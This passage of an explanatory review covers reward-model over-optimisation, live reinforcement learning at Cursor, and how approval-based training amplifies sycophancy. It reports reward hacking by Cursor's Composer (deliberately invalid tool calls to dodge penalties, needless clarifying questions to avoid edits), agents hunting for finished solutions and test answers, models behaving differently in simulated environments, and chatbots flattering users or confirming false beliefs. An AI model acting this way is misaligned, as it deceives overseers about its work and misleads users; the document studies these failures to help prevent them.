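In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show why even unlimited ratings of the old version can fail to solve the problem. They treat over-optimisation as a result of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

Their argument applies to a reward model that is misspecified, which means that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. Training then finds the best compromise for the replies in the log. Call those parameters $\theta^\circ$, and call the best compromise for the new model's replies $\theta^*$. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the reward model's average loss on the new model's replies, then

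$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^\circ)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^*)$$

The two sides are equal when the new model is the same as the old one, but they usually differ otherwise. If they differ, collecting more ratings of old replies won't close the gap, because those ratings bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$.

Suppose the true quality of an answer depends only on its length and peaks at five sentences. Answers of one, two, three and four sentences are worth 0, 7, 12 and 15 points. The old model writes one to four sentences, equally often, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best line through those four scores rises by 5 points per sentence, so it gives an eight-sentence answer 36 points, although that answer is worth only 7. A million more ratings of short answers would not change the line, and a model trained on its scores would write longer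 and longer answers.

A reward model that could fit a curve would do better here. Real reward models have billions of parameters, so they can fit patterns far more complicated than a line, and it is hard to know how misspecified they are. But even a very flexible model has to extrapolate to eight-sentence answers if nobody has rated any.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose focusing the reward model on the old replies that the new model is most likely to write. They first fit a reward model to comparisons of the starting model's replies, as is usual, and then train the language model against it with PPO for 100,000 samples.

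At that point the researchers return to the original pairs. They calculate how likely the current model is to write each reply, and give each pair the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred reply and $y^-$ the other. If the current model is three times as likely as the old one to write the first and half as likely to write the second, the pair counts 1.5 times. The formula has no terms for the conversations or the raters, because the method assumes that neither has changed and those terms cancel out.

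They retrain the reward model on the weighted pairs and resume PPO with it. They also move the reference point of the KL penalty to the current model, since the new reward model should be most accurate there. They then repeat the cycle without collecting new replies or labels.

To test this, the researchers let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters, as Gao and colleagues had done. It also judged how often the trained model's replies beat reference answers:

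| Model and task | Standard training | Two rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each other row comes from a single run. The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. They also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, with a rise from 57.0% to 70.4% on summaries. The extra work increased training time by about 19%.

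Moving the reference point produced much of the improvement. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore required no change to the reward model. Weakening the KL penalty instead did not match the full method.

The weights were also very mild. Raw weights would have varied wildly, so the researchers capped them and raised them to the power 0.001. As a result, a pair that has become a billion times more likely counts about 0.2% more than an unchanged pair, and one that has become a billion times less likely counts about 2% less. The comparisons do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so it is unclear how much the weighting adds to retraining alone. The researchers did use raw weights in a toy problem with a two-number output and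 a tiny reward model. There the method came close to the best possible result in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

The method is harder to use on a product's log, where the old model's probabilities may be missing and successive models can differ far more than two stages of one training run. The weights also don't correct for changes in what users ask for, such as new requests for images, or for a redesign that changes how often users click.

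### Adapting without new labels

Several methods use the new model's replies but ask nobody to rate them. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, had the new model write ten replies to each prompt and grouped those with the same meaning. If a group was large enough, they treated a reply from it as better than one from outside it, and added these artificial pairs to the human ones. This raised the win rate against a reference model from 46.8% to 50.2% in a simulated evaluation. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method for summaries, it averaged 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO, and its results varied widely between runs. The method rewards whatever the model says most often. If a chatbot adds a farewell to most of its replies, the farewell could count as evidence of quality.

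In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that their reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different replies to the same prompt as training went on. They therefore adjusted its training on the old comparisons so that its scores for the new replies would differ more. On a test of helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the starting model in 39% of comparisons after one round, 62% after two and 73% after three, but only 67% after four. Larger score differences make training easier, but they don't guarantee that the better reply gets the higher score.

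Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to make a reward model represent old and new replies similarly. Their method, DIAL, trains a critic to tell the two apart from the reward model's internal representation of the text. It also trains the reward model to prevent the critic from doing so, while still predicting people's choices between the old replies. If this succeeds, the reward model can no longer rely on features that occur only in old replies.

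Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during PPO on prompts that looked potentially harmful, where the right response was either to help or to refuse. After each pass through the data, they sampled new replies and adapted the reward model to them. Averaged over three runs, the language model improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. But the test used one small dataset with clear right answers. Wu and Choudhury also warn that the reward model could learn to match old and new text without carrying over what people liked. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the same true preferences apply to old and new text, so DIAL can't detect that raters have changed their minds.

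### Refreshed reward models

The direct remedy is to have people judge the new model's replies and retrain the reward model on their judgements. Meta's developers did this for Llama 2 in 2023. Dou and colleagues object that it takes a lot of time and money.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much fresh feedback helps, building on similar work that Anthropic published in 2022. They used a stronger AI model in place of the human expert. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A copy of the model being trained graded its work, and the stronger model periodically commented on new samples so that the grader could learn from the comments.

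The researchers compared each result with the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. A grader without any expert feedback achieved 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. A grader regularly fine-tuned on fresh reviews achieved 80–100% for stories and 100% for research plans. The weaker grader had never learned from the expert, so this isn't a pure comparison of old and fresh feedback.

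When the grader for stories learned only from the expert's numerical scores, each update made it accurate again, but over-optimisation set in within 200 training steps every time. A grader that learned from the same number of full written reviews held up much better, with 800 steps between updates. A thumbs-up is more like a bare score than a written review, so reward models trained on clicks may need frequent updates. Delaying updates is also risky, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

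The clearest comparison between a fixed and a refreshed reward comes from a task without human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. Testing every proposal would have cost too much, so GPT-6 Sol predicted the results from the records of 100 real experiments, and those predictions served as the reward. The records stayed fixed in one version, while in the other the researchers periodically ran the proposals predicted to do best and added the real results to the records.

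With fixed records, the predictor ranked 72% of proposal pairs correctly after 16 training steps, but only 37% after 128. With refreshed records, it still ranked 61% correctly. Accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because training favours proposals that the predictor overrates. In one case, the predictor with fixed records predicted that a certain change of optimiser would help, when it actually did harm. That change grew from 30% to 79% of the training proposals for that model family. With refreshed records, the real result was added early, and the share fell to 8%.

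It also mattered which proposals were tested. With 200 real experiments each, testing the proposals with the best predictions led to an average gain of 17.1 on the paper's scale, while testing randomly chosen proposals from the current model led to a gain of 10.8. A fixed set of 200 records led to a gain of 14.8. An overestimate does the most damage when it affects the best-rated proposals, because training is about to make them more common. A chatbot's users run a similar test whenever a new version goes live, since its replies are the kind that its reward model scored highly.

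## Redeploying often to collect fresh feedback

A company that releases new versions often enough can train on users' reactions directly, without a reward model to predict them. It releases a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) and records how people react to it. Then it trains the model further on those reactions, releases the new checkpoint and repeats the process. Each batch of feedback is therefore about the latest checkpoint's replies to current users' requests.

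### The policy gradient

This kind of training relies on the policy gradient, a formula for changing a model so that its average reward $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of change in the model's parameters $\theta$ that increases the quantity after it fastest. For each reply $y$, training moves the parameters in the direction that makes that reply more likely, in proportion to its reward $r$, or in the opposite direction if the reward is negative.

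The formula comes from a short calculation. For one prompt, the average reward is the sum of each reply's probability times its reward. Changing the parameters changes how often the model gives a reply, but not how a user reacts to it, so only the probabilities vary:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

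The last step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is that quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own replies, so a developer can estimate it from a sample of them. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

When the replies come from another model, the same calculation can adjust the new model in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, users approve of reply A 50% of the time and reply B 70% of the time. The new model gives B 80% of the time, and one adjustable number sets the balance between the two. Each approval of B pushes that number towards B by 0.2, and each approval of A pushes it towards A by 0.8. The rarer reply gets the bigger push to make up for how seldom the new model gives it.

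Among 1,000 of the new model's replies, 560 approvals of B push towards B by a total of 112, and 100 approvals of A push back by 80, so B becomes more likely, as it should. The old model gave A 80% of the time, so among 1,000 of its replies, 140 approvals of B push by only 28, while 400 approvals of A push back by 320. Training the new model on the old model's log would therefore favour the worse reply. Importance weights would correct this, with the loss of precision described earlier. Releasing the new model and collecting new reactions makes the weights unnecessary.

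### Cursor Tab

The best-documented examples come from Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name. SpaceXAI had acquired the company by July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the predicted edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key.

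Often nobody could guess what a programmer will do next, and in those cases it is best to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, handled this in 2022. A small separate model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language, and Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor's developers wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they trained it with the policy gradient.

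In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

If an accepted suggestion is rewarded with 0.75, a rejected one with −0.25 and no suggestion with 0, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average of −0.15. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise the threshold to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

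In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, they accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30%, rejections fell by about 30%.

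These figures are good evidence that accepted and rejected suggestions can train a useful model. They are weaker evidence that the short cycle helps, because Jackson and colleagues did not compare Tab with a model trained on the same kind of feedback after a week's delay.

The open-source reinforcement learning project RLinf tried to reproduce the method in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). Its developers modified a code editor plug-in to record a rejection if the user made another edit or did not press Tab within ten seconds. They didn't have enough real users, so they had a language model score the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This shows the algorithm can raise a score, but the same language model provided both the training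 signal and the final scores, so real programmers might not have noticed such a large improvement.

### Composer

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Composer learns mostly in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated Cursor sessions in which the model attempts each task several times and earns rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions because programmers are harder to simulate than their computers.

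Each of Cursor's training cycles takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automatic tests on the new checkpoint, including CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its own engineers' work. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint. Releasing checkpoints this often keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being updated.

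Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would also encourage over-optimisation. For example, if users prefer slightly shorter explanations of an edit, repeated training on one batch could make the explanations much shorter than anyone liked. A fresh batch would show that further cuts no longer help.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Those two gains also resemble the behaviour the training rewards, so they are stronger evidence that the training met its target than that the resulting software was better.

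### Two reward hacks

Composer twice learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and Composer completes a kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call counts as 0 because the example is discarded. Training therefore made real attempts less likely, and because the probabilities sum to one, broken calls became more common without being rewarded. Swaminathan and Joachims had warned of a similar loophole in logged data. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

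The second hack was harder to recognise because it involved asking clarifying questions, which are sometimes useful. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and the reward never began to encourage editing again, however many questions it asked. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor's developers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward function, but they have not published the new formula.

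Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. This works well for Tab because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing, whereas someone who asks an agent for an edit is waiting for one. Meta's user-signal models were biased against clarifying questions, which went unrated, because the alternative was a thumbs-up. Composer had the opposite bias because the alternative to a question was often a penalty.

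### How much real users help

Jackson and colleagues say reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users are trying to finish their work, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report that developers can use to improve the reward.

Some shortcuts disappear outside a simulation. Robinson (2026) reports in *Recursive Model Improvement* that, during training for a newer model, Cursor's agents searched a project's stored history for the finished solution and looked online for copies of public tests with the answers. A programmer who wants a new feature usually has no finished solution for the agent to find. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes detect a simulated environment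 and use tricks there that they don't use in production.

Cursor's own examples are less reassuring, because in both cases the reward favoured the wrong behaviour even with real users involved. The needless questions may well have annoyed people, but the behaviour kept spreading until staff saw the drop in edits. The argument that a higher reward means a better model also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which isn't true in a reward hack.

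Users can expose a hack only if they find out that something went wrong. Programmers often do because the code fails when they run it, though not when the flaw is a hidden security hole. With Composer, their feedback usually arrives within an hour.

The argument is weaker when the reward is a user's approval of a conversation. The user may never learn that an answer was wrong, so no later feedback offsets the thumbs-up. Meta's models also said needless farewells to real users, and the version that did so most still received more hearts. Frequent releases would have kept those reactions current but would not have made them a better measure of quality.

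### Online and offline training compared

Researchers have tested the value of fresh replies in more controlled experiments, where a reward model or an answer checker judges the replies instead of live users. Here, "online" means that the model keeps writing new replies during training, and "offline" means that it learns from a fixed set.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same loss, which was similar to DPO's. A "gold" model again stood in for human judges, labelling pairs of replies from four public datasets. The offline model trained on those pairs. The online model trained on new replies, judged by a smaller preference model that had been fitted to the same pairs. Although online training used no extra labels from the gold model, it produced better replies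 at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and reached a higher peak quality, on all four datasets.

The researchers then tested several explanations. They saved every reply and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline model on the result. Although this model saw the same examples, it did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that replies can be slightly out of date. Using pairs written by strong, fully trained models barely helped either, but using data close to what the starting model would write did help. Offline models also became better than online models at picking the preferred reply from a pair, with 60–70% accuracy, while the online models did no better than guessing. The online models still wrote better replies.

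The models in that study are small and old by current standards, but *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in a more modern one. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the training replies. A reward model ranked replies to real users' prompts from WildChat, and a program checked the answers to mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged the replies for the two chat columns.

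| Source of replies | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Starting model only (offline) | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Copy updated every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9 |
| Copy updated every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Copy updated every 5 steps | 58.5 | 49.8 | – |
| Current model (online) | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |

Updating the copy only occasionally captured most of the benefit. On mathematics, updating it every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, but on chat, training with a 100-step gap was too unstable. The chat results may overstate the improvement because the reward model favoured long replies and online training made replies longer, although AlpacaEval's scores correct for length.

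Newer systems often train on replies from a version of the model that is a few updates old, so that writing and training can happen at the same time. According to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), developers limit the delay, restore on-policy updates, or change the training objective to tolerate older data. *GAC* (2026) tested training on replies that were 16 updates old, using seven reasoning benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training on fresh replies scored 53.8%, the paper's own method for older replies scored 53.7%, and two earlier correction methods scored 4 to 5 points below fresh replies. At 32 updates, training without any correction collapsed.

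The current evidence favours fresh replies but doesn't show that they must be perfectly fresh. These experiments measured delay in updates, which is hard to convert into hours or releases. Cassano says Cursor takes very large steps in live training, so one missed release could matter more than several of the experiments' small updates. Because a reward model judged the replies in the experiments, a company could get much of the benefit of fresh replies without releasing anything. The evidence for collecting fresh reactions comes more from the refreshed reward models described in the previous section, and the evidence for fresh conversations comes more from Meta's A/B test.

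### The costs of speed

A live product usually gives one reply to each request and gets at most one reaction. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped Cursor with its infrastructure, explains that a model in simulation can try the same task 16 or 128 times. If it succeeds in 15 of 16 attempts, the developer knows the task is easy and learns the most from the one failure. After a single success on a live task, the developer can't tell whether the model did something clever or the task was trivial.

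Live training therefore needs very large batches. A developer would need roughly 370,000 suggestions from each version just to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 30.3%. Tab can show that many in a short time, but a specialised product with a few thousand users can't.

Strictly on-policy training also wastes computing power, because the processors that update the model have to wait for users to generate the next batch. Cassano calls the method "pretty inefficient" for this reason. In Composer's simulated training, the model generates text while updates are running. Dzhulgakov estimates that slightly stale data may reduce the quality of learning by a few percent, but that the extra computing more than makes up for this.

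Live training can't build a useful model from nothing. People won't use a bad assistant, so it would get no feedback. A model can also learn only from replies it tries. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes this limit for online preference training in general. Cursor first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation, and Dzhulgakov describes live training as "the cherry on top". Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about a larger model that Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, mentions trillions of tokens of stored Cursor data and reinforcement learning in constructed environments, but it doesn't mention live training.

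Short cycles also leave little time for safety testing. Cursor has to collect data, train, test and release within Composer's five-hour cycle. Automatic tests can run in that time, but weeks of expert use can't, and tests only find the kinds of fault their designers thought of. Suppose each release has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 0.5% with five releases a year and about 77% with four a day. Small updates are probably less risky than large ones, and a company that can release in hours can also replace a bad version in hours. But users have to find the fault first, and replacing the model doesn't restore files the agent has already deleted.

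Long-running agents create another difficulty. If a task takes six hours and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five, the user's feedback applies to a version that Cursor has already replaced. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be rarer but clearer, since the user judges a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cassano says Cursor is shortening its cycle for now but will later have to lengthen it for longer tasks.

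A developer could keep the redeployment cycle short by discarding late feedback, but this would change what the model learns. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that filtering by completion time can favour short replies. In the experiments in *DORA* (2026), replies that finished after an update had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for those that finished before it, and came from harder problems. A coding agent trained only on feedback that arrives quickly would likewise learn mostly from short jobs.

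Late feedback is also hard to assign to a particular decision. One session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a user who rejects the result may be reacting to a single wrong command near the start. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added written feedback aimed at specific points in a session, a form of the self-distillation described earlier. For example, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor gives the teacher a reminder of the available tools. Robinson describes this as part of Composer's reinforcement learning, where developers can inspect the whole attempt. A user who comes back after six hours and writes "this doesn't work" gives them much less information about what went wrong.

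## Why training on approval favours pleasing replies

If users click thumbs-up more often when a chatbot tells them they are right, training on those clicks will make it say so more often, including when they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case. This explanation depends on users rating such replies higher.

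### Ratings of conversations with Claude

The largest study of real ratings, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential". This differs slightly from sycophancy and means the risk that the chatbot distorts a user's beliefs or takes over the user's value judgements or actions. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's theory that the police are stalking them, declare a husband a narcissist after hearing one side of a quarrel, or write every message in a courtship for the user to send word for word. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

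The researchers classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each kind of distortion, they compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the share across all rated interactions. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory or regretting a message.

| What the chatbot may distort | Thumbs-up share where there was moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up share where there were signs of actual harm |
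|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The difference in the last column probably depends on whether users noticed the harm. Signs of harm to judgements and actions often included regret, as when someone wrote "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. People with distorted beliefs mostly kept believing them, so they had no reason to complain.

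These ratings don't prove that users liked the distortion itself. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who asks for a finished love letter and gets one may click thumbs-up because Claude did as they asked. The pattern held across subject areas, so a tendency to rate conversations about relationships generously doesn't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that if users had found these exchanges unpleasant, the ratings should have shown it.

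### Experiments with agreeable replies

Experiments can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning people to different replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,405 people in three experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

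Participants rated the approving replies higher every time, by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point quality scale for the imagined conflicts and by 0.46 for the real ones. After the live chats, people who had received approval were also 0.61 points more willing to use the chatbot again and 1.03 points more convinced that they had been right. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

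The chatbots in the live chats were rather extreme. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The second version's lower ratings may therefore reflect people's dislike of being told off more than their enjoyment of being told they are right. The researchers had no neutral version because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing an affirming chatbot with an impartial one, and adds a challenging chatbot in two of its studies.

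The preprint also reports that participants called the approving chatbot objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Users won't give flattery a lower rating if they can't tell it from an honest opinion.

Other evidence suggests that the preference has a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had each of 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. The first version had no special instructions, the second was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, the third to be mildly sycophantic, and the fourth to be strongly sycophantic.

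People rated the accuracy-first version lowest. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The sycophantic versions behaved very differently from the ordinary one but did not score significantly higher. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. At the end, the accuracy-first version still had the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

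If these results carry over to a real product, ratings would do little to make an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, but they would work against a developer's attempt to make it less so. The study had about 50 people per version, which is too few to settle this, and it could have missed small differences between the ordinary and the sycophantic versions. Naveed and Fain also couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the accuracy-first version expressed it.

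### How training amplifies agreement

A modest preference among raters can become a larger change in a model's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how much larger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training a model against a reward model that has learned from people's judgements.

Suppose a user writes that cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with this false belief and 0 if it corrects it. As described earlier, the ideal result of training multiplies the starting model's probability for a reply with reward $r$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Write $\eta=1/\beta$ for the strength of training, so that a weaker KL penalty means a larger $\eta$. The new rate of agreement is the starting model's average of $A e^{\eta r}$ divided by its average of $e^{\eta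 r}$. Subtracting the old rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\,e^{\eta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\eta r}\big]}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The covariance is positive, and agreement therefore increases, exactly when the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average value of $e^{\eta r}$ than its other replies. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't favour false replies in general.

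Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance is $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$, where $p$ is the probability that the starting model agrees, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\eta r}$ over its agreeing and correcting replies.

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, agreeing replies get a reward of 1.0, correcting replies get 0.6, and $\eta=1$. Then $m_1=e^{1.0}\approx2.718$ and $m_0=e^{0.6}\approx1.822$, so the covariance is $0.3\times0.7\times0.896\approx0.188$. The average of $e^{\eta r}$ over all replies is $0.3\times2.718+0.7\times1.822\approx2.091$. Dividing the covariance by this average gives about 0.09, so agreement rises by 9 percentage points, to 39%.

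When training is weak, $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1+\eta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting replies. In the example this gives 8.4 points, close to the exact answer. For weak training, then, only the gap in average reward decides whether agreement rises or falls.

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why a confident model changes less. It is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30% of the time, but about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. The second model writes few agreeing replies for training to reward. The table shows the rate of agreement after training, with the same rewards of 1.0 and 0.6.

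| Training strength $\eta$ | Starting from 30% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 96% | 36% |

Confidence protects a model well against light training but much less against heavy training, which can turn a rare habit into a common one.

Under stronger training, average rewards can also wrongly predict whether agreement will become more common, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards. Suppose correcting replies still all score 0.6, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0.4 and one in ten, perhaps an especially charming one, scores 2.0. Agreeing replies now average only 0.56, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect agreement to become rarer. Very weak training does make it slightly rarer, but with $\eta=1$ it rises from 30% to about 33%, and with $\eta=2$ to about 49%.

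Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing the highest-scoring of several replies, where only the ranking matters. If every agreeing reply scores even slightly above every correcting one, the highest-scoring of four replies will agree whenever at least one of them does. The model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time, whether the gap in reward is 0.4 or 0.004.

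All these results assume that training finds the exact optimum. A real training run may stop short of it or exploit flaws in the reward model that are unrelated to agreement.

### Where the gap in reward comes from

A reward model trained on comparisons learns to favour agreement from pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If raters choose the agreeing reply with probability $P$, its score under the Bradley–Terry formula is $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ higher than the correcting reply's. Shapira and colleagues average this difference over all such pairs and prove that agreeing replies get the higher average reward exactly when the average difference is positive. The proof assumes that the formula fits people's choices and that the reward model has unlimited data.

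A small bias can be enough. The gap of 0.4 in the example corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing reply 60% of the time. But a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. But the average score difference is about −0.09, so the reward model would favour correction on average.

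Clicks on single replies can create the same gap. If users give a heart to 0.12% of replies that agree with them and 0.08% of replies that correct them, an accurate user-signal model's raw scores for the two kinds of reply will also differ by about 0.4.

Raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive reply kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes make the bias worse when users rate replies to their own prompts. A user who wrote that rice keeps for two weeks presumably believes it, while an independent annotator might know that it doesn't. Ratings from a product nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt, so if the conjecture is right, training on them is especially likely to produce sycophancy.

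Nobody has tested this directly. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval raised quality ratings less for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, which doesn't fit the conjecture very well. But participants read a single reply about the imagined conflicts and had a conversation about the real ones, so the results are hard to compare.

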